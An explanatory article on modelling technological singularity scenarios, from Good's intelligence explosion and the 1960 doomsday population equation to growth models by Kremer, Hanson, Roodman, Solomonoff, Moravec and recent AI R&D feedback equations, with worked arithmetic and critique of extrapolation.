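# Computer simulation of technological singularity scenarios: methods, results and limits

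## What a singularity scenario is and what it means to simulate one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future change in which technology advances so fast, or produces such capable machines, that past experience is no longer a guide to what comes next. In most accounts, computers help to design better computers, which then design even better ones. A singularity scenario describes how such a change might happen. Since about 1960, mathematicians, economists, computer scientists and forecasters have tried to work out these scenarios by calculation as well as by argument. Some have fitted curves to world population figures, others have written large computer programs with many uncertain inputs, and others have asked people to play the parts of governments and AI companies.

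Nobody has observed a singularity, so nobody can check a simulation of one against the real event the way meteorologists check a forecast against the weather that followed. The simulation's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what its builder put into it and what question it is meant to answer.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under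 control". He had already written of an "explosion" in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, which left open whether the outcome would be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. In 1965 he also wrongly thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the century.

Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment. But he thought that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost, so machines were unlikely to stop at human ability.

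The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises of his argument are that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

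The explosion depends on the step from AI+ to AI++, and Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for that step. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small or slow to arrive. If each machine designs a successor and the successive gains are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, every machine improves on the last, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 22 per cent better than the first. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink like this and that come quickly. The size and speed of the gains are hard to establish by verbal argument, which is a good reason to use calculations.

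Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". He quotes a 1996 version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are programs running on those same computers, each doubling halves the calendar time the next one takes, from two years to one, then to six months. Machines could in principle get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse, though Chalmers thinks the two processes would work well together.

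### Nine meanings of one word

The word "singularity" came from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam (1958) used the term as an analogy in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician. Recalling a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, he wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was summarising the conversation, so the phrase is not a quotation from von Neumann, and he did not mention self-improving machines in the passage.

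The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he joined it to Good's runaway process and to the claim that nobody can predict what lies on the far side. By the time the philosopher Anders Sandberg surveyed the field, the word had, in his view, "an unfortunately large number of meanings". Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine:

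- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it
- self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more technology
- intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop
- emergence of superintelligence: minds well beyond the human level come into existence
- prediction horizon: change becomes so rapid, or intelligence so great, that people today cannot foresee what follows
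- phase transition: life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when artificial minds succeed humanity
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability, until a crisis changes the rules
- inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when speeding up turns into slowing down
- infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible

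He found three main groupings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had made much the same division in a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog.

These differences matter for simulating a singularity. Accelerating change is a claim about a long trend, so historical records bear on it, and it can hold with or without AI. Sandberg doubts that long historical series can support or refute an intelligence explosion, which is a claim about a mechanism. The prediction horizon is a limit on what people today can know. It is hard to reconcile with the bolder versions of accelerating change, in which technology follows curves smooth enough to predict the future from. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* later divided the intelligence explosion by what AI has to improve for progress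 to run away: software alone, software and chip technology, or both of these and chip manufacturing.

### Model, simulation, scenario and forecast

People often use these four words interchangeably, but a small example can show how they differ. Suppose a technology's capability today is 1 on some scale. Its first doubling takes ten years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

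That description is already a model: a simplified set of assumptions and rules that stands for a real process. A little arithmetic shows what it implies. The doublings take 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … years, and however many terms one adds, the sum never passes 20. After n doublings the capability is 2ⁿ and the elapsed time is 20(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. Put together, these give the capability X at time t:

X(t) = 20 / (20 − t)

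This kind of growth, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, is called hyperbolic. The curve rises without limit as t approaches 20, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Equivalently, capability X grows at a rate of X²/20 a year, so a technology twice as capable improves four times as fast.

A simulation runs the model step by step. The simplest program doubles the capability, halves the time until the next doubling and repeats. After ten doublings, the capability is 1,024 and the simulated time is about a week short of year 20. The twentieth doubling takes ten minutes and the thirtieth about six-tenths of a second. The program never reaches year 20 because there is always another, shorter doubling before it.

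Another programmer might advance time in one-year steps and add X²/20 at each step. That program reaches year 20 without trouble and prints a capability of about 9.6, although the model has no finite value at that point. The coarse time step causes the error. A simulation can thus misrepresent its own model, whether or not the model represents the world accurately.

A scenario is one coherent course of events, whether or not anyone thinks it likely. In one that fits the example, a chip company hands more and more design work to its own software, and its product doubles in capability by year 10 and again by year 15. By year 18, new designs arrive faster than the company can refit its factories, and growth stalls until it builds new ones. This scenario includes details that the equation lacks, such as a company, a reason for the speed-up and a stage of the process that can't keep up.

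A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range attached, such as "there is a 30 per cent chance that the second doubling will be complete by year 15". The model puts that doubling at exactly year 15, but its output becomes a forecast only when someone states how much confidence to place in it. Readers can then judge the forecaster against what happens, especially over many forecasts.

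Two other ideas use the same vocabulary but are separate subjects. One is the hypothesis that our world is a computer simulation. The other is a thesis in the philosophy of science that computer simulation is a technological singularity, since it displaces humans from the centre of knowledge production.

### Three ways to grow

Two more familiar kinds of growth make the example look less strange. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, here ten years. The curve keeps getting steeper but has a finite value at every date. Logistic growth levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg writes the rule as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X′ is the rate of growth, K is the ceiling and r sets the pace. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as X nears K. In the table, the ceiling is 16 and r is set so that the first doubling again takes ten years.

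| Year | Each doubling half as long | Every doubling ten years | Levelling off at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 17.5 | 8 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 19 | 20 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 | no finite value | 4 | 3.8 |
| 40 | no value | 16 | 9.3 |
| 100 | no value | 1,024 | 15.9 |

For the first ten years the three columns are almost the same, and the explosive curve is the lowest. An observer in year 10 with slightly inaccurate measurements could not tell which curve the technology was following. The exponential and levelling curves are still within about 7 per cent of each other at year 20.

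There are general reasons to expect growth to reach a ceiling. Sandberg points out that growth that consumes physical resources cannot stay exponential for ever, because even a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time. Knowledge is less clearly bounded, though the stock of useful facts about nature might be finite, and the remaining ones might get harder to find. Neither consideration determines how high the ceiling is, and if it is a million times today's level, growth over the next few decades could still look explosive.

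### When the curve goes to infinity

The formula for the explosive curve divides by zero at year 20. One response is to reject such models. The economists Hakenes and Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, took roughly this approach. They required any plausible account of growing knowledge to avoid infinite knowledge in finite time, which ruled out the equations that produce it.

Sandberg objects that this assumes a highly simplified model holds for all time. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force between two point masses goes to infinity as the distance shrinks to zero. Astronomers still use the theory for planets, and take the infinity as a sign of where it stops applying. Sandberg quotes Johansen and Sornette, who call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime.

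This seems right, but it also limits what one can conclude from the date. In the example, no laboratory will complete one doubling in ten minutes and the next in five, so the rule has to break before year 20. It might break in the final month or in year 12, and the equation doesn't determine which. A plateau, a collapse or slower growth from a much higher level could follow.

A historical singularity doesn't need an infinite curve either. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line and at some point passes a constant human level. The change may still feel sudden, because people are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence below their own. Growth can also accelerate without becoming infinite. Suppose a technology's successive doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4, and so on. The sum of these times is infinite, so the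 curve stays finite at every date, yet the technology completes 82 doublings by year 50. For people living through such growth, it would matter little that the curve never became infinite. Chalmers accordingly requires infinite growth only in a "very strict" sense of the word "singularity", and takes Good's intelligence explosion as its core meaning whether or not anything diverges.

### What a simulation is for

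Prediction is the most demanding use because the rule and the numbers both have to be right and stay right until the predicted date. Sandberg called the usefulness of dates obtained by fitting models to data "debatable" in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011), a shorter version of his survey. He gives some of the reasons in the longer version. Records are fuller for recent times, recent events look more dramatic, and people who already expect a certain kind of singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that contain one.

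A simulation can also show what follows from a set of assumptions, whether or not they are true. If each doubling in the example takes 80 per cent as long as the last, instead of half, the singularity moves from year 20 to year 50. At 90 per cent it moves to year 100. If no doubling can take less than a year, perhaps because someone has to build a factory, there is no singularity. After year 18.75 the technology doubles once a year, which is ordinary exponential growth, ten times as fast as at the start.

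Sandberg's most solid finding is also conditional. In the models he surveyed, even small increasing returns, where growth makes further growth easier, can produce radical growth. He does not treat the number of explosive models as evidence that an explosion is coming, because equations with that kind of feedback tend to produce explosive growth. He is more concerned with whether models with a strong connection to reality do so too.

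He himself defends the exercise by pointing to a third use. Models "force us to show our assumptions", he writes, and their predictions may matter less than seeing how the outcome shifts when an assumption changes. Someone who argues that a singularity must follow because technology is speeding up has skipped at least two questions: whether the doubling times shrink by a fixed fraction or merely shrink, and whether any step has a minimum length. Building the small program requires an answer to both. The starting value contains a further assumption, since "capability 1" presupposes a scale on which twice as much means something definite. Chalmers similarly assumes that a single measure can assign a value of intelligence to any system, and he grants that a critic might reject this.

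## Extending historical growth curves to a date

World population has a clearer scale than "capability", because doubling the number of people has a definite meaning, and it has a long record. In 1960, three researchers in the University of Illinois electrical engineering department fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data and extended the curve, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed. A month before it, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

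### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. The result is the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, thought that people might be an exception. People communicate, so they can form what the paper calls coalitions against nature, and a bigger coalition may be a more effective one. The three therefore let the growth rate per person, births minus deaths, rise with the number of people N instead of falling. Solving that equation gives

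N = K / (t₀ − t)ᵏ

where t is the date, t₀ is "doomsday", and K and k are constants to be found from data. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed merely to copy another, and chose the constants that brought the curve closest to them:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

Estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, the formula roughly amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. At the start of 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising that number to the power 0.990 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The table compares the formula's values for 1 January with the mid-year figures in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*.

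| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 14% |
| 2024 | 63.0 | 8.2 | 34% |

On this curve, a population doubles in about half the time remaining. (The paper states this fraction as 0.445, but its own constants give 0.50.) *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the resulting doubling time as five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

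The choice of 13 November 2026 as the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and he pointed to the margin of five and a half years in the small print. The date is still consistent with the fitted value of 2026.87, which falls in mid-November.

Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite, as Time reported in 1960 in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* The subtitle of the original paper makes the result conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a social control on fertility that would hold the population at a chosen level, and estimated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. The systems scientist Luis Rocha relies on the peoplo-stat passage in *Prediction misses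 the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), and complains that critics of the failed date have missed the original paper's tongue-in-cheek tone.

Von Foerster and colleagues also made a serious estimate of the error in their doomsday date, which they put at about ten years. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure only the error in the curve's constants and are valid only if its shape is correct. There was already a sign that the shape could not hold at all times. Extrapolated backwards, the formula puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, but astronomers of the time thought the universe was 24 billion years old. Von Foerster and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to their assumption of communication,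 which has no meaning so far back. They did not consider whether another assumption might fail in the future.

### When population left the curve, and why

Accounts of when the formula failed differ by more than twenty years. Sandberg puts the break at 1970, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The two dates can be reconciled by distinguishing population size from its growth rate.

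World population growth peaked at roughly 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The doomsday formula gives only about 1.6 per cent for that year, so for a while the population was growing faster than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists the follow-ups that *Science* printed, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, noted that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

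The growth rate in the formula rises every year and passed 2.3 per cent in 1984, when the real rate had been falling for two decades. Actual population had risen above the curve in the 1960s and 1970s, which hid the divergence in growth rates until the curve caught up in the early 1990s. Comparing growth rates instead of population totals could have revealed the failure at least ten years sooner.

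The reason was that people chose to have fewer children, not that there was famine or a lack of room. Cohen names this choice as the possibility that von Foerster left out. IBTimes UK lists the usual causes: easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities.

The formula is wrong even if doomsday is moved to the spring of 2032, the far end of its stated margin. With the other constants unchanged, it then gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

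The extrapolation has failed, but the curve fits the data for recent centuries well. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, calls the agreement exceptional from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. In the same article, the economist Javier Birchenall says the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless laws.

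The failure also leaves open whether feedback can drive growth in general. It shows that one loop, in which more people led to still more people, broke down. Scott Alexander argued in an essay read on the SSC Podcast (2019) that the acceleration had depended on population growth and stopped when that growth slowed. A different loop would need its own evidence. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth has already returned as a hypothesis about software.

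### Kremer's mechanism

A growth curve alone does not show which of the mechanisms behind it will fail. The economist Michael Kremer proposed some of these mechanisms in a 1993 paper on population and technology since one million BC. Sandberg sets out the equations, and the derivation takes a few lines.

Let L be the number of people, A the level of technology and Y total output, mostly food. Output depends on people and technology together:

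Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1

Since the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of people on the same land with the same tools produces less than twice as much food. Kremer then makes Malthus's assumption. Whenever there is food to spare, the population grows until output per person is back at a fixed subsistence level ȳ, so Y = ȳL. Putting the two equations together gives

L = constant × A^((1−α)/α)

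Technology therefore sets the size of the population. If α is one half, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 1 per cent more people.

The other half of the loop concerns ideas. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that inventors build on existing technology, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people: A′ = BLA, where B is a constant. The population's growth rate is (1−α)/α times technology's growth rate, and hence

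L′ = [B(1−α)/α] L²

The number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population, so the population follows a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity. To match the 1960 curve, with k rounded to 1, the constant of proportionality must be 1/179 billion. A population of 300 million then grows by 0.17 per cent a year, and a population of 3 billion by 1.7 per cent.

At 8.3 billion people, the population should be growing by 4.6 per cent a year, but it is growing by less than 1 per cent. The derivation helps locate the faulty assumption. After 1960 output rose much faster than population, so output per head rose far above subsistence and the equation Y = ȳL no longer held. The claim that more people produce more ideas might still be correct, because slow population growth does not test it. Von Foerster's formula cannot separate the link between output and population from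 the link between population and ideas, since the only quantity it tracks is the number of people.

A mechanism can also be tested against evidence other than the growth curve. Kremer found that the population growth rate had historically been roughly proportional to population, but that is close to restating the hyperbola. His more interesting test compares inhabited regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have pulled ahead. By about 1500 the Old World was far ahead in both technology and population density, followed by the Americas, with Australia and Tasmania a long way behind. The comparison covers only a handful of regions, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate, but it does not depend on estimates of ancient world population.

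Some models of this family include limits that end hyperbolic growth. Rein Taagepera's 1979 model adds natural resources that people use up, and its growth is hyperbolic only while population and technology are small and resources plentiful. If resources run short first, the population levels off and probably declines. If recycling develops in time, hyperbolic growth continues until some other limit intervenes. Sergey Kapitza kept the rule that growth is proportional to the square of population but capped how fast human beings can reproduce. This removes the singularity and makes 2000 the year when growth starts to slow. Kapitza published that version in 2006, so it can hardly count as a prediction of the slowdown, but it shows that a modest change to the equation can remove the infinity and leave the account of the past almost intact.

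### Waves, steps and chance

Later curve-fitters moved from population towards economic output, and they disagreed about what shape lay in the data.

In a 2001 paper on world population, economic output and financial indices, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette kept the singularity but added oscillations to the growth curve. They fitted powers of (T − t), the time left before a critical date T, and allowed the exponent to be a complex number. The real part of the exponent produces the acceleration, and the imaginary part produces an oscillation that quickens as T approaches. If crests come 80 and 40 years before T, for example, the next ones come at 20 and 10. Physicists see such patterns when materials are about to fail. The spacing of the crests helps to estimate T, as does the steepness of the curve. But wars, plagues and slumps make any long historical series fluctuate, and a formula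 with an adjustable wave will usually match some of those fluctuations.

Johansen and Sornette estimated that the present era would end in 2052, give or take ten years. They concluded that no innovation of the kind seen before could prevent the change, because innovation helps bring the singularity about. A fitted curve is weak support for that conclusion. Fewer births had already slowed population growth by 2001, without any invention having to outpace it.

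In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson interpreted estimates of world output over the last two million years as a series of growth modes. In his reading, the economy grows at a nearly constant rate for a very long time, then switches to a rate about a hundred times faster in less than one of its old doubling times. His best fit combined three exponential modes with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, which correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry. A hyperbola fitted the same series less well.

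In Hanson's estimates, the economy's doubling time fell from 224,000 years to 909 and then to 6.3, by factors of 246 and 144. Another drop of that size would give an economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. Hanson also suggested that each growth mode might last for a similar number of doublings, which would put the next transition somewhere in this century. Both inferences generalise from two past jumps. The figure of 6.3 years is also somewhat doubtful, since it implies growth of almost 12 per cent a year, far more than the world economy has ever sustained. It must reflect where the fitted curve is heading more than measured growth.

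If growth follows a hyperbola, it accelerates continuously, so the approach to a singularity is visible for decades. In Hanson's account, the growth rate rises in steps, with no visible sign of the next one until a new technology takes hold. A long period of steady growth is therefore no reason to think a singularity is far off.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added chance to an accelerating growth curve. Roodman used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his equation, one part of growth is proportional to output and another to output raised to a power above 1, while random shocks push output up or down at every moment. A shock that raises output has lasting effects because a larger economy grows faster. Output becomes infinite at a different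 date in each simulated history, so the model produces a range of dates, with a median of 2047.

Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves something out, above all natural resources, and he did not offer 2047 as a date to plan around. If the model includes resources that production uses up, output can collapse instead of exploding. He concluded that the world economy looks unstable over the long run, in either direction. He also noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the fitted model predicts. This caveat seems the most serious, because population growth showed the same shortfall against its curve in the 1970s. The random shocks widen the range of dates, but every date in it still assumes that the accelerating equation holds. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it has already stopped holding would halve all of Roodman's probabilities.

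### How much the past can settle

The early part of all these series is guesswork. The 1960 formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, while the US Census Bureau's table of historical estimates, compiled from many scholars' work, ranges from 170 to 400 million. For the year 1000, the formula gives 187 million and the table 254 to 345 million. The points that von Foerster and colleagues took from encyclopedias and almanacs lay close to their curve, so their ancient figures were presumably lower than those historians now prefer. The claim that the formula fits two millennia depends on those figures. Ediev's praise is easier to defend because it covers only the period from 1600 onward.

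Estimates of ancient economic output are even less reliable than those of ancient population. Nobody recorded output, so economic historians largely estimate it by multiplying population by an assumed income per person near subsistence. When population and output both seem to follow a hyperbola, much of the agreement arises because the output figures are calculated from the same population guesses.

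Even good data give only a rough date. If k is exactly 1, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on doomsday, so two population figures are enough to calculate the date. With 1.65 billion people in 1900 and 3.02 billion in 1960, the line reaches zero in 2032. Changing the 1900 figure to 1.5 billion moves the date to 2019, and changing it to 1.8 billion moves it to 2048. An error of 9 per cent in the 1900 figure therefore shifts doomsday by 13 to 16 years. More data points narrow the uncertainty less than independent points would, because most people alive in one decade were alive in the decade before, and an unusual period moves several neighbouring estimates off the curve together. The margin of 5.5 years was therefore probably too narrow even if the curve was right.

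A straight line through the reciprocals of world population in 1960 and 2000 reaches zero, the point at which population would become infinite, in 2038. A line through the values for 2000 and 2024 reaches zero in 2097, because growth has fallen behind the earlier hyperbola. Any growing population yields a date by this method, so a date alone is not evidence of a singularity, and one that keeps moving later as new figures come in is evidence against it.

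Some writers have counted milestones, such as the first cells, the first tools, printing and computers, instead of using population or output. The physicist Theodore Modis gathered lists of these milestones from several sources and assumed that a shorter gap before the next milestone meant a bigger jump in complexity. His best fit was a logistic curve with the present about halfway along, which implied that change should soon slow down. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted the same milestones and concluded that the rate of fundamental change was doubling every decade. Modis replied in 2006, criticizing Kurzweil's method and disputing the independence of the data.

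Modis's criticism of the data is reasonable, but it also applies to his own curve. Someone with the usual bias towards recent events might list milestones from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the sequence converges on the present. Someone with the same bias in 1800 would have produced a list that converged on 1800. Sandberg cites Jürgen Schmidhuber on how easily people pick milestones that match their expectations, even unintentionally.

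The dates from this kind of work vary widely. Gerald Hawkins's equation for "mindsteps", fundamental shifts in human thinking, rests on five data points and converges on 2053. Laurent Nottale and colleagues found an accelerating rhythm in the economic crises of Western civilisation that ends around 2080. Robert Aunger, who studied how societies and other systems control flows of energy, also found shrinking gaps between transitions, but he thought the gaps had levelled off over the past century, which would rule out a singularity. D. J. LePoire's curves for the subfields of physics put the midpoint of the whole science in 1925.

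Population figures are much better data than milestones, but even they are compatible with very different futures. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the 1960 formula, suggests setting doomsday at 2100 and k at 1.17, which also gives a reasonable-looking fit. The 2100 curve can be scaled so that it and the original both give 2.79 billion for 1960. For 1900, the original then gives 1.48 billion and the 2100 curve 1.84 billion, against a usual estimate of 1.65 billion. For 1800, they give 0.83 and 1.14 billion, against a usual estimate of about 1 billion. The original is too low and the 2100 curve too high by similar amounts in both years, so a reader in 1960 who trusted those estimates would have had little reason to prefer either. For 2020, the original gives 26.6 billion and the 2100 curve 5.4 billion, while the actual population was 7.9 billion.

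## Equations for technology that improves itself

World population stopped growing hyperbolically because people stopped having more children as output rose. If machines do the research, technological growth no longer depends on family size. Better technology makes research labour cheaper and more plentiful, and the added labour improves technology further. Since the 1980s several people have written equations for this feedback loop. Growth accelerates in most of them, but whether it reaches infinity in finite time depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

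### Solomonoff's growing community

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff wrote down an early version. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when a machine with human problem-solving ability is cheap enough to buy by the thousand. Such machines could do computer science alongside the people already doing it. Let c be the size of this mixed community, with the human part counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on machines. The community then grows at the rate

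c′ = Rx

R is scaled so that one year's budget at R = 1 would buy, at the starting price, machine capacity equal to that of the whole human community.

A second equation covers the price of computing. In 1985 the power that a dollar bought was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff attributed this to the human community and assumed that a community twice as large would need only two years:

(ln x)′ = Ac, with A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733

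Dividing the first equation by the second gives c dc = (R/A) dx. Both c and x start at 1, so integration gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1). Solving this for Rx and substituting it into the first equation leaves c alone:

c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The rate of growth rises with the square of the community's size, as it did in the population hyperbola, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. To find that time, one adds up dc/c′ from c = 1 to infinity. With b = 2R/A − 1, the sum is

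T = (2/A) × arctan(√b)/√b

For R = 1, b is 10.54 and T is 4.52 years. (For R = 0.01, b is negative and a logarithm replaces the arctangent.) The dates Solomonoff printed, which Sandberg repeats, are slightly later.

| Spending R | Blow-up, exact integration (years) | Blow-up as Solomonoff printed it (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.00 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.38 | 21.51 |

The gaps are only five to seven weeks and do not affect the argument. Solomonoff did not explain how he got his figures, but the gaps may come from a coarse time step, which tends to make a program reach a singularity late.

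In this model, spending a hundredth as much delays the singularity by only 17 years. At still lower budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, because the buyer has to wait for computers to become ten times cheaper, which takes that long if their price halves every four years.

In 1985, Solomonoff estimated that the hardware for one human brain would cost about ten million dollars, so the hardware for ten thousand would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and the infinity would arrive around 2036. This assumes that somebody has worked out the software by then, and Solomonoff thought the necessary general theory of problem solving might take 1 to 50 years.

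He did not expect an infinite community of computer scientists, and settled for a growth factor of at least 100. In the exact solution for R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, and it passes 100 times its original size about six weeks before the singularity. He recognised that the equations were most likely to fail if computing stopped getting cheaper. It had kept getting cheaper only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he admitted that belief in the next such step was partly faith. The equations have no term for this risk, so doubling the community always halves the time to the next doubling, however many of the easy improvements it has already made.

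### Moravec's variants

The roboticist Hans Moravec simplified the loop further in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He assumed that every addition to "world knowledge" W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people work at a steady pace, W grows at a steady rate and V grows exponentially. This is Moore's law, the long-observed regular doubling of what chips can do. If computers produce the knowledge instead, W grows at the rate V, so V′ = V², and the solution is another hyperbola.

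Sandberg describes another version that adds the people and the computers together. Its solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which has a singularity at t = 0. Long before that date, it is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law. If computer speed at first doubles every two years, V stays within about 1 per cent of the plain exponential until 13 years before the singularity, and is about 55 per cent above it three years before.

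Moravec returned to the subject four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation x′ = x^((n+1)/n) and got

x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ

which blows up at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. Any exponent above 1 is enough, and a smaller excess only means a longer wait.

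Whether the exponent exceeds 1 was already in dispute by 1999. *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999), a mailing-list message, quotes Hal Finney's objection that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power. Finney expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. Current models represent each of these effects with a separate parameter.

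### The idea production function

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, roughly how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Apart from a constant,

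A′ = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The two exponents are easier to read after dividing by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

A′/A = E^λ / A^β

Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way, λ is below 1. Doubling the quality of the software divides the growth rate by 2^β, because researchers make the easy improvements first and the remaining ones take more work. With a fixed human staff and β = 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and quality rises linearly.

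Full automation changes this because research effort E then depends on software efficiency A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, which means the returns ratio r = λ/β has to exceed 1.

To keep the growth rate steady, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time software quality doubles. Under full automation, doubling software quality only doubles research effort. If the ratio r is 0.8, effort would have to grow 2.4 times, so progress slows. If r is 1.39, effort only has to grow 1.65 times, and the surplus speeds up the next doubling. When people do the research, r only affects how fast a company has to hire, but once software does it, r determines whether the company's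 progress accelerates without hiring.

The assumption that better software yields proportionally more researchers is well founded when the improvement lets the same system run on fewer chips. It is weaker when the improvement makes the system more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this "potentially questionable". One excellent researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case their assumption understates the effect.

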